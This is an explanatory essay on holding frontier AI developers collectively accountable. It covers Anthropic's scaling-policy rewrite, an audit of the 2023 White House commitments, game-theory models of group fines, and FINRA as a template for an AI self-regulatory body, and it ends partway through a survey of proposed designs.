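# Collective accountability for frontier AI developers: industry self-regulation with a government backstop

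## What it means to hold a group of AI developers accountable

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Most attempts to hold them accountable for the safety of their models deal with one company at a time. A smaller set of proposals treats them as a group. Under these proposals, the companies would adopt common rules, monitor one another, and all stand to lose something if the arrangement broke down.

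Under firm-level accountability, each firm answers only for its own conduct or the harm it caused. A restaurant that fails a hygiene inspection has to close, but the restaurant next door stays open. Under group-level (or collective) accountability, what happens to each firm depends partly on the conduct or results of the whole group. If one flatmate on a joint lease stops paying, the landlord can demand the missing rent from any of the others, so each has a reason to care who moves in and whether the others pay on time. The rule is hard on a flatmate who always pays, and careful firms can make the same complaint about a collective scheme.

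### Who writes the rules

Who bears the consequences is a separate question from who writes and enforces the rules. In self-regulation, firms write and apply their own rules without being legally required to. In co-regulation, an industry writes or applies the rules and the state approves, supervises or enforces them. Industries usually act through a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members. In its strong form, an SRO works under a government agency. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority writes rules for American stockbrokers, fines them and can bar them from the trade, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it.

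A government backstop is the public rule, regulator or penalty that applies if the industry scheme fails or a firm stays outside it. Its trigger is the event or finding that brings it into force. The arrangements range from almost no government involvement to a great deal.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What a firm risks by breaking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo promise | The firm | The firm, plus anyone who reads what it publishes | Embarrassment |
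| Industry code | The firms together | Usually each firm for itself, sometimes a trade body | Embarrassment, perhaps expulsion |
| Supervised SRO | The industry body, subject to a public agency | The body's inspectors, with the agency above them | Fines, suspension, loss of the right to trade |
| Direct regulation | A legislature or agency | Public inspectors or auditors whom the state licenses | Legal penalties |

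Frontier AI in 2026 sits mostly in the upper half of this table. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning that same month, is an attempt to move down a row. Some direct regulation also exists, although developers still draft their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish these frameworks, as Anthropic (2026) notes in a post on its own safety policy.

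### Why frontier AI raises the question

Few companies develop frontier AI. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, counts twelve companies that had adopted frameworks of this sort by March 2026. A scheme with a dozen members could include most of the companies that matter, whereas a restaurant scheme of that size could not.

AI developers also move faster than lawmakers. According to Anthropic, language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first safety policy in 2023, but by early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. Even safety studies lag behind the models. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn whether its models gave real help with dangerous biology, and found that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

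Firms have much of the knowledge needed to write the rules. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, start from the premises that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that their incentives do not match the public interest, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. The first premise is a reason to let the industry write the rules, but the second is a reason not to trust it with that job. *From Principles to Rules* recommends mandating broad principles by law, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how firms comply, and writing more specific rules as public expertise grows. The paper also assumes that a regulator can judge whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than it can draft detailed rules, which, if true, also supports co-regulation.

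The harm could also be far larger than a developer could pay for. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns events with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. That pandemic cost the world trillions of dollars. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, the largest on record, raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Even if a court awarded victims all of that money, most of such a loss would remain unpaid. Lawyers call a defendant in this position judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful.

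Competition is the hardest problem. Suppose two labs have equally strong models and each could spend three more months on safeguards. If only one waits, it alone loses customers, staff and investment, while everyone, including its rival, benefits from the added safety. Much of the danger also remains if the rival goes ahead. Each lab may therefore go ahead even though both would prefer that both wait.

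Competition for staff can also spread responsible practices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes this mechanism but objects that a lab that races to the frontier to set a good example also induces its rivals to race. The story is Amodei's own account. The effect he describes is plausible for practices that help with hiring, but much less plausible for a long pause that hands the market to a competitor.

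### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of the company frameworks and for a time sounded the firmest. It rested on if-then commitments, in which the company named capability thresholds and attached a set of safeguards to each. One threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree build a biological weapon. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

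Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table that separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It had earlier presented protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft by hostile states as its own future obligation, but this protection now appears only among the recommendations.

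Anthropic's main reason is competition. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. In the accompanying post, Anthropic adds that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It also cites an anti-regulatory political climate and the need, at the higher levels, for safeguards that no company could build alone. Williams and Freund report a further, less flattering justification. Because crossing a threshold would trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare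 that it had crossed one.

The new text keeps some duties to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at the same level can make that argument, it will delay if necessary to match their safety. Neither duty covers a close race against careless rivals, which is the case Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified in its changelog that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which is true of any company. By July, the policy included a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

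The public may have lost less from Anthropic's policy change than the headlines suggested. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. They also note that, from the second version on, a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic relax its own measures if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They conclude that candour about constraints is better than a promise the company would not have kept, though they worry that other firms will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

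That is a fair verdict on the company's honesty, but the arrangement provides weak accountability in either version. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within Anthropic's governance. No competitor, regulator or member of the public has a vote or a remedy. The new safety goals work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met a goal on testing its safeguards nearly three months early, after comparing its automated system with the results of its rewards programme for outside testers. The claim may well be true, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result itself.

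Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, according to KTVU, which drew on the Associated Press. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Either way, a firm can restrain itself without a pledge that obliges it to, but it can also stop when it likes. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that carried the announcement, that control over a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Anthropic was willing, and Amodei used the same essay to call for mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations that they license.

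### The White House commitments of 2023

Several firms can sign the same promise without taking responsibility for whether the others keep it. In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They intended to follow these commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, but nobody set a date for that regulation or an event that would trigger it.

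In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the companies had done. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording, and searched the companies' own publications up to 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company earned a point when the researchers found sufficient public evidence. A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the companies had mostly not undertaken to publish such evidence.

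The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, ahead of Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, where the average was about 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which is inconsistent with its scores for individual companies.) Some secrecy about security is reasonable, because a full account of a firm's defences would help a thief. The 34.4% average on rewards for outsiders who report flaws is harder to excuse, because the rewards work only if outsiders know about them. The best result was 92.2%, on marking AI-generated audio and images, in large part because companies that make no such models passed automatically.

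The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety founded in 2023, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. The data do not establish that membership caused the difference. The association's members include the largest frontier labs, all six had signed the commitments in the first round, and several of the commitments suit a company that trains its own models far better than one that mostly does not. The scores also do not show whether signing led any company to change its behaviour.

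These figures describe the industry as it was at the end of 2024, but the design flaw Wang and colleagues found does not depend on the scores. The White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies' conduct or inform the public about it, and much of the commitments' wording was too vague to check. One clause, for example, commits the firms to "protecting children" without further detail. The researchers recommend precise commitments tailored to each kind of company, with public reports on compliance, for instance six months after signing.

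A collective scheme needs members, a way to deal with firms that would rather stay out, and rules specific enough to check. Exemptions from other legal burdens can give firms a reason to join. Someone has to monitor compliance, and there have to be penalties when one member or the whole group falls short. The scheme also needs liability rules to decide who pays for a disaster when the responsible firm cannot afford to, and a government backstop in case these measures fail.

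## How a group penalty changes what each firm does

A penalty on a group works only if it changes what the members do, and each member will weigh the cost of taking care against the savings. Economists first studied this calculation in teams whose members share a reward, but the same reasoning applies to firms that share a fine.

### Why sharing weakens effort

Suppose five partners divide their firm's profits equally. One of them could do extra work that would earn the firm $100, but the effort would be worthwhile to her only if she got at least $50 for it. The five together would gain from the work, but her share is only $20, so she doesn't do it. Economists call this moral hazard, which means that people take too little care when others bear part of the cost.

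Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams whose members see only their joint result, so they cannot pay each other according to how hard each one worked. He showed that if the members divide exactly what they earn, no formula for dividing it gives all of them enough reason to work.

Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on Holmstrom's article, fills in the proof. Let x be the team's earnings, aᵢ the effort of member i, vᵢ(aᵢ) the cost of that effort to her, and sᵢ(x) her share of the earnings. The team does best when the last bit of each member's effort brings in exactly what it costs:

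∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

Each member, however, looks at her own pay, and stops working where

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, which means that every member gains a full dollar whenever the team earns one more dollar. A team of five cannot do this, because it would have to pay out five dollars for each extra dollar it earned.

This short argument covers only formulas in which pay changes smoothly with earnings. Border's fuller proof also rules out sudden jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target. If earnings fall one dollar short of the best result, nobody knows who slacked, so each person's pay has to fall by about a dollar to deter slacking. Total pay would have to fall by five dollars, but the team has only one dollar less to share.

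The solution is to let money leave the team. Each partner receives a fixed bonus, large enough to make her effort worthwhile, if the team reaches the best result, and nothing if it falls short. Anyone who slacks then loses her whole bonus. Somebody outside the team has to keep the money after a failure, which Holmstrom saw as a new role for the owner of a firm. In regulation, the state can be the one that keeps it.

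Under the all-or-nothing bonus, a partner who expects a colleague to slack will lose the bonus whatever she does, so she may as well slack too. The scheme can therefore lead everyone to work hard or everyone to slack. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, says that Holmstrom's solution does not always work for people who dislike risk. He describes a "massacre" contract for them, which punishes everyone but one member after a bad result and can sometimes produce the best effort without any money leaving the team. A regulator would struggle to defend using such a contract for AI labs, because it would let one lab off for no reason.

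### Charging every firm for the whole harm

Regulators meet the same difficulty with runoff from farms. They can measure the pollution in a river, but they cannot cheaply trace it to a field, and the weather changes the reading whatever the farmers do. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, which appeared in a journal in 1988, proposed charging each farmer according to the state of the river. If x is the pollution in the water and x̄ is the target, farmer i pays

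Tᵢ(x) = tᵢ(x − x̄) + kᵢ when pollution is above the target, and

Tᵢ(x) = tᵢ(x − x̄) when it is at or below the target.

The first part is a per-unit charge at rate tᵢ. It becomes a subsidy when the river is cleaner than the target. The second part, kᵢ, is a fixed penalty for missing the target by any amount.

The regulator can use either part alone or combine them. Let Cᵢ(aᵢ) be what it costs farmer i to cut pollution to the degree aᵢ, E the average over all kinds of weather, and F the probability that the river stays within the target. A farmer who wants to keep her total costs down will then do what is best for society if

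tᵢ = −Cᵢ′(aᵢ) / E[∂x/∂aᵢ], with no fixed penalty, or

kᵢ = Cᵢ′(aᵢ) / (∂F/∂aᵢ), with no charge per unit,

where the regulator works out both at the socially best level of effort. The formula for kᵢ balances two things a farmer would compare anyway. A little more care costs her something, and it also makes the penalty a little less likely. The penalty has to be large enough for the second to cover the first.

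When every unit of pollution does the same harm, the formula for tᵢ gives a rate equal to the harm from one unit. Each farmer then pays for every extra unit in the river as if it were entirely hers, so the farmers' payments add up to far more than the damage. Segerson saw no reason why a regulator's receipts should match the damage, and dropping that requirement removes the free-riding.

Her scheme lets farmers choose their own methods, which suits an industry that knows more about its work than its regulator does. Once running, it also needs no inspection of individual farms. Setting it up is harder, because the regulator has to estimate the damage, the farmers' costs and each farm's effect on the river.

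### Five labs and a fine of $40 million

The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. Suppose five labs must meet a group standard, such as a limit on the number of serious safety incidents across the industry in a year. Each lab can spend $1 million on extra care, which cuts the chance of missing the standard by 5 percentage points. Missing it causes $40 million of harm, so each lab's extra care prevents $2 million of harm on average, twice what it costs.

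If the state fines the group $40 million after a miss and the five labs split the bill, each pays $8 million. Taking care saves a lab 5% of that, or $0.4 million, but costs $1 million, so the lab doesn't do it. If each lab has to pay the full $40 million, the saving rises to $2 million and the lab takes care. But the state then collects $200 million for $40 million of harm.

A smaller fine could also work. Under Segerson's formula, the fixed penalty must be at least $1 million divided by 0.05, or $20 million per lab, to make this precaution worthwhile. But a lab facing a $22 million fine would skip a precaution that cost $1.5 million and cut the risk by the same 5 points, even though it would prevent $2 million of harm. A regulator who does not know the labs' costs is safer charging each lab for the full harm.

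The labs might also respond to such a fine by agreeing that all five will take care. This would cost them $5 million in total and lower the chance of a miss by 25 percentage points, which would reduce even the shared fine by $10 million on average. If the labs could hold one another to that agreement, the fine would not need to be multiplied. With each lab facing the full $40 million, however, labs acting together would pay up to $10 million for a precaution that prevents only $2 million of harm.

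Hiding the miss may be cheaper than any precaution. When each firm is accountable only for itself, a lab stands to gain by exposing a rival's failure. Under the multiplied fine, exposing it would cost the lab $40 million and the five labs together $200 million, so every insider who could expose a failure has a reason to keep quiet. Segerson's farmers cannot hide a miss this way because the regulator measures the river, and a group standard for AI would also need evidence that the labs do not control.

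The multiplied fine also makes membership expensive. Assume that a miss still happens in one year out of ten even when every lab is careful. Each lab then expects to pay $4 million a year in fines and $1 million for care, while a lab outside the scheme pays neither. The state could reduce this burden by giving each member $3.2 million every year. Members would still have an incentive to take care, because they would receive the payment whether or not the group met the standard. On average, the state would then keep only $4 million a year in total, the same as the expected harm.

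Even if the scheme is compulsory, a firm can leave the business. Segerson points out that farmers cannot refuse a tax and go on farming, but they can give up farming, so a government that wants to keep them has to limit the tax. AI labs could also move their training to another country. Multiplying the penalty by five works only for failures whose penalties the labs can pay, such as a missed incident target, and not for a catastrophe that would leave them unable to pay in any case.

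### Which firms join

Many industry schemes are voluntary. The state sets an industry-wide target and threatens to impose something worse if the industry misses it. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2003; final version published 2008), Dawson and Segerson asked which firms would join when the threat is an emissions tax.

In one model, two identical firms each emit 10 units if left alone. Each firm's profit is 100 − (10 − e)², where e is its emissions. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 to 16. A tax of $4 a unit would achieve that and leave each firm with a profit of $64. If both firms volunteer, each cuts 2 units and earns $96. If only one volunteers, it cuts all 4 units and earns $84, while the other cuts nothing and earns $100. Each firm would rather leave the cuts to the other, but would also rather volunteer alone than pay the tax, so exactly one joins.

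Five firms with the same profit formula, asked to cut their total from 50 units to 40, would face these choices:

| Firms that join | Profit of each firm that joins | Profit of each firm that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $64, because the tax applies |
| 1 | $0 | $100 |
| 2 | $75 | $100 |
| 3 | $89 | $100 |
| 4 | $94 | $100 |
| 5 | $96 | – |

One firm would not meet the target alone, because it would be better off paying the tax, but two firms together would. If either of them left, the agreement would collapse and the leaver would earn $64 instead of $75. A third firm has no reason to join, because it earns $100 outside the agreement and would earn $89 inside it. Dawson and Segerson prove that, in general, the only stable agreement that meets the target is the smallest one whose members still prefer it to the tax. Firms leave any larger group until one more departure would make the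 agreement collapse.

The industry may also fail to form an agreement at all. With these numbers, a firm that expects no one else to join will stay out too. All the firms would prefer a two-member agreement to none, so they have good reason to reach one, but one firm has to join first.

Even a successful agreement wastes money. In the five-firm case, the two members together give up $50 of profit to cut 10 units, while the tax would have spread the cuts evenly across all five firms at a cost of $20, excluding tax payments. The industry still prefers the agreement because it avoids the tax. Dawson and Segerson also consider a threat of efficient regulation that takes no money from the firms. Only an agreement that included every firm could then meet the target, but the industry would gain nothing by volunteering. Firms want to avoid the threatened policy only if it would leave them worse off,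 and the worse off it would leave them, the fewer volunteers are needed to prevent it.

The model assumes that members do what they promised. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, object that even a voluntary agreement has to be enforced, and that enforcement costs money. Xepapadeas (2004) cites Canadian figures that support their objection. Industries that relied only on self-monitoring or voluntary compliance had a compliance rating of 60%, compared with an average of 94% in industries with federal regulations and consistent inspections. The gap is wide, though the two sets of industries may have differed in other ways.

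Frontier AI differs from the pollution model in a more basic way. Pollution adds up, so two clean firms can make up for three dirty ones. Segerson's (2022) review, *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management*, contrasts such cases with "weakest-link" problems, in which the worst member determines the result for everyone. The theft of a dangerous model is a weakest-link problem, because excellent security at four labs protects nobody if thieves can take an equally capable model from a careless fifth.

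An agreement between two labs out of five would be useless against that danger. But free-riding is less tempting with this kind of danger. If the backstop applies as soon as any one lab falls short, no lab can rely on the others to avoid it, so each has a strong reason to do its part, but only if it trusts all four others to do theirs. A target for the whole industry therefore suits risks that add up across labs, such as the number of fraudulent messages that people write with AI. For risks that depend on the worst lab, the scheme has to include every lab that matters.

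### Experiments with group charges

Economists have tested group charges mostly in the laboratory. *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards* (Spraggon 1998, final version 2002) tested four schemes based on the ideas of Holmstrom and Segerson. Some brought groups to the target, but none ensured that each individual complied, so people who had chosen the socially best action could still face heavy fines.

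*Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions* (Spraggon 2007) used the same basic design and gives detailed results. Groups of six played 25 rounds. In each round, every player privately chose a number, up to 100 in the simplest version. Higher numbers earned the player more but counted as pollution. Without a target, the six would have chosen 100 each, or 600 in total. The target for the group's total was 150. Every player paid 0.3 for each unit above the target and received 0.3 for each unit below it. A player could earn the most by choosing 25, whatever the others chose.

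The charge worked well when the players were identical and knew one another's payoffs. Total pollution in their groups averaged 158, and they achieved 96% of the possible gain to society. In groups of three large and three small polluters, total pollution averaged 170, and the groups achieved 85% of the possible gain. The large polluters in these mixed groups should have chosen 50 but averaged 35, and the small ones should have chosen 0 but averaged 22. Small polluters could not go below zero, so any mistake they made added to the pollution. The large polluters ended up with about C$7 each and the small ones with about C$14.

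Players who knew less about their group did worse. In mixed groups whose members knew neither the group's size nor the others' payoffs, total pollution averaged 197, and some large polluters went bankrupt. Spraggon ran only three groups in each condition, and the fully informed groups played at a different university from the rest, so the differences between conditions are tentative. The fall in total pollution from 600 to between 150 and 200 is large enough to be credible despite these limitations.

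*Ambient-based pollution mechanisms* (Suter, Vossler and Poe, 2009) reports experiments in which differences in firm size also mattered, although earlier theory had implied that they would not. Frontier developers range from start-ups to some of the largest companies in the world, so a charge designed for firms of equal size would probably work poorly for them.

Spraggon's rules also let players profit by colluding. Six identical players who each chose 25 earned 13.75 each per round. If all six had chosen zero, the subsidy would have raised that to 50 each at the regulator's expense, and they would have cut more than the harm justified. A player who broke such a deal by going back to 25 would have gained only 1.25, which is a weak incentive for people who expect to play together again.

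Whether players can talk therefore matters a good deal. In *An Experimental Test of Ambient-Based Mechanisms for Nonpoint Source Pollution Control*, Vossler, Poe and colleagues compared a charge-and-subsidy scheme, a fixed penalty, and a combination of the two. In half the sessions, players could hold free, non-binding discussions. In *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance* (2006), Vossler, Poe and colleagues report that talking made fixed fines more efficient. This fits the theory, because under a fixed fine it can be as stable for everyone to be careless as for everyone to take care, and players who talk can agree to take care.

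A charge per unit depends less on discussion among firms. In *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008), both group taxes tested brought emissions close to the social optimum when players could not communicate. Frontier developers already talk to one another through the Frontier Model Forum. That contact would be useful under a fixed penalty, but a subsidy for beating the target would encourage developers to exploit it.

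Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas (2005) studied group charges among polluters who also harm one another, much as one AI lab's accident could damage the reputation of the others. Spraggon counts their experiment among those in which group charges led people to comply with a standard. A group can comply without being efficient, however, by cutting pollution far too much.

Microcredit provides evidence from outside the laboratory, because lenders often make neighbours liable for one another's debts. Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan ran two randomised trials with a bank in the Philippines. In the first, the bank removed joint liability from existing groups of borrowers. In the second, it offered loans with joint liability in some villages and individual liability in others. Borrowers still met in groups in both trials, and they defaulted no more often when each was liable only for her own loan.

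That result is evidence against joint liability, but one would expect joint liability to add little in this setting because the bank knows exactly who has paid. The regular meetings may also have kept some pressure on borrowers to repay, even without a shared penalty. If so, regular contact between AI labs could be useful on its own.

Evidence from students, farmers and borrowers is an imperfect guide to how a handful of large companies would behave. Spraggon's players seem to have found their task very hard, and those with less information often chose lower numbers than they should have or chose more randomly. A company with lawyers and a finance department would calculate better, which would bring its behaviour closer to what theory predicts, including the conspiracies. The players also could not hide their pollution, and they saw the result of every round immediately, whereas a lab might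 go years without a serious incident and learn little about whether its care had made any difference.

Rivalry is a bigger difference between farmers and AI labs. A farmer gains almost nothing when a neighbour pays a fine, but an AI lab may gain customers when a rival does. Spraggon warns that firms could refuse to comply to impose heavy costs on competitors that comply. In the example of the five labs, a rich developer could accept a fine of $40 million because its four rivals would have to pay the same, and one of them might not survive it. The laboratory experiments make it credible that a group charge can move a group towards a target, but they offer much less assurance that fierce competitors wouldn't use the charge to harm each other.

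### When to hold the group accountable

If a regulator can tell which lab caused a failure, firm-level accountability is usually better. In the example, fining only the responsible lab $40 million gives each lab the same $2 million incentive to take care, and the state collects $40 million instead of $200 million. The other four labs pay nothing and have no motive to help with a cover-up. A group penalty is attractive when outsiders cannot see what each firm did, or when several firms contribute to the harm and nobody can tell how much each one caused.

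If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious software, the developer's records may well show that its model was used, and penalizing that developer is enough. It is much harder to say which lab is responsible when all of them shorten their safety testing because the others have. Each can truthfully say that it was responding to its rivals. An industry-wide standard, such as one for the average time labs spend on testing before a release, addresses this problem more directly.

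Group-level accountability also requires members to be able to see and influence one another, and this is the condition that frontier AI meets least well. Flatmates on a joint lease can notice when one of them loses a job. If labs know no more about their rivals than the regulator does, a group penalty can still make each lab more careful, provided each faces the full fine, but it cannot make them supervise one another. AI developers can judge one another's technical work better than most officials can, and they hire one another's staff. But they guard their model weights and training methods closely, and no lab can order a competitor to delay a release.

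A shared fine works better in a small group. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that small teams can have more efficient contracts than large ones when an employer sees only the joint output. If two labs split the $40 million fine, care is worth $1 million to each, which is exactly what it costs. If five labs split it, care is worth $0.4 million to each. Twelve companies had adopted frontier safety frameworks by March 2026, and if they split the fine, care would be worth less than $0.2 million to each. Charging each of the twelve in full would raise $480 million for the same $40 million of harm.

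## Industry bodies that write and enforce rules for their members

A shared fine can make AI labs more careful, but an industry body can also write rules for them and send inspectors to check that they comply. The main American proposals of 2026 for an AI industry body start from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for stockbrokers.

### How FINRA works

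Brokerage firms have to join FINRA. As Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, it is the only registration option for firms that trade securities for customers, so a firm that leaves FINRA has to leave the business. Mandatory membership removes the free-riding that weakens voluntary agreements.

FINRA oversaw about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Its board includes people from member firms, but governors who represent the public must outnumber them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report that some people still worry about "composition drift", where public governors acquire new conflicts of interest and the board can lose sight of the public interest even though they still outnumber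 the industry governors.

The industry provides most of FINRA's funding. FINRA's operating revenue in 2025 was $1.66 billion, after it returned $150 million to its members in rebates. About 60% came from regulatory fees, which depend on factors such as a firm's trading volume, income, staff and branches. Another 23% came from charges for specific services, such as examinations for new brokers, and the remaining 17% came from contract work, mainly for other regulators.

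If FINRA relied on fines for income, it would have an incentive to find more offences to punish. According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, the organisation sets its operating budget as if it will collect no fines, and does not base anyone's pay on them. Its board can spend fine money only on four kinds of project, such as new inspection software or education for investors. FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025.

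To change a rule, FINRA consults its members and other interested groups, then files the change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees it. Thomas describes two tracks. A minor change takes effect on publication, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it while the public comments. A major rewrite needs public comment and SEC approval before it takes effect, which often takes a few months. Fees go through the SEC as well, so FINRA cannot raise the price of membership without the SEC knowing.

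FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate suspected violations. They can seek fines, repayment to customers, suspension or expulsion. People from other member firms can judge some cases. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

In 2025, FINRA carried out 970 inspections scheduled according to risk and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations that had a specific cause. It referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or the police. FINRA bars individuals far more often than it expels firms. In 2025, it expelled one firm, suspended four, and barred 187 individuals from the industry. From 2020 to 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*, it expelled 19 firms and barred individuals 1,102 times.

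### The odd-eighths scandal

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. In the early 1990s, those dealers quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994, the finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, for 70 of the 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks they studied.

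The dealers' habit of avoiding odd eighths cost investors money. A dealer earns money by buying at one price and selling at a slightly higher one. If he buys at $20 and sells at $20⅛, the gap is 12.5 cents a share. If every dealer avoids odd eighths, the smallest possible gap is 25 cents. On 1,000 shares that one customer sells and another buys, the dealer earns $250 instead of $125. Soon after newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the best-known stocks began to use odd eighths.

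In 1996, the SEC concluded that the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) had failed to police dealers properly and that dealers had too much influence over it. NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement. It had already moved regulation into a subsidiary separate from its market business. Thomas notes that the SEC also required more varied boards, including seats for the public. FINRA was formed in 2007, when NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

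Thomas sees the scandal as a point in favour of the SRO model because a new body can copy the reforms that followed. That is reasonable, but those reforms depended on two things that an AI body might lack. Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because they had the dealers' price quotes. Outsiders have no comparable record of how labs test their models, so an AI body would have to publish one. The SEC also had the legal power to force changes on the association. If no agency had that power over a private AI body, critics could embarrass it but not force it to change.

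### What the Constitution allows

A voluntary industry body can write whatever rules its members accept. But once Congress requires firms to join and obey it, the body is using government power. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts allow a private body to help a government agency but not to replace it, so the agency must keep control.

FINRA tried to expel a Utah brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast-track procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and Alpine might have gone out of business while it waited. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine would probably win its claim that this gave a private body too much power. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to request a review had run out, but it let the rest of FINRA's case continue.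 The Supreme Court declined to hear the dispute in 2025.

In 2020, Congress created a private authority to write and enforce safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing, under the Federal Trade Commission. An appeals court in New Orleans struck the law down in 2022 because the Commission had too little control over the rules. Congress then gave the Commission the power to change them. In 2024, the same court accepted the amended rule-making system but rejected the authority's enforcement powers, while another appeals court, in St. Louis, upheld the law. In June 2025, the Supreme Court set both rulings aside and told the lower courts to reconsider the cases in light of a decision it had made three days earlier. That decision let the Federal Communications Commission rely on a private company for help with a telephone subsidy programme in which that agency kept the final decisions for itself.

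Under these decisions, an AI body could probably write rules if an agency above it could reject or amend them. Emergency powers to stop the release of a dangerous model within hours would be harder to defend, because the Alpine decision suggests that courts may object if a private body can ruin a firm before any official has reviewed the case. A court might accept a short suspension, since it does less damage than expulsion. A safer design would let the body recommend a suspension and have an official on call to order it.

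### Four designs for AI

In April 2026, Thomas proposed building on the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. By his account, every major frontier lab except xAI belongs to it. Under his plan, Congress would create a new agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds to join a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The agency would recognise the Forum as that SRO, which would give the Forum the legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight it lacks.

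In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a looser arrangement. His paper, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, asks the United States to set up a standards body that would test the most capable models before release. Labs would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

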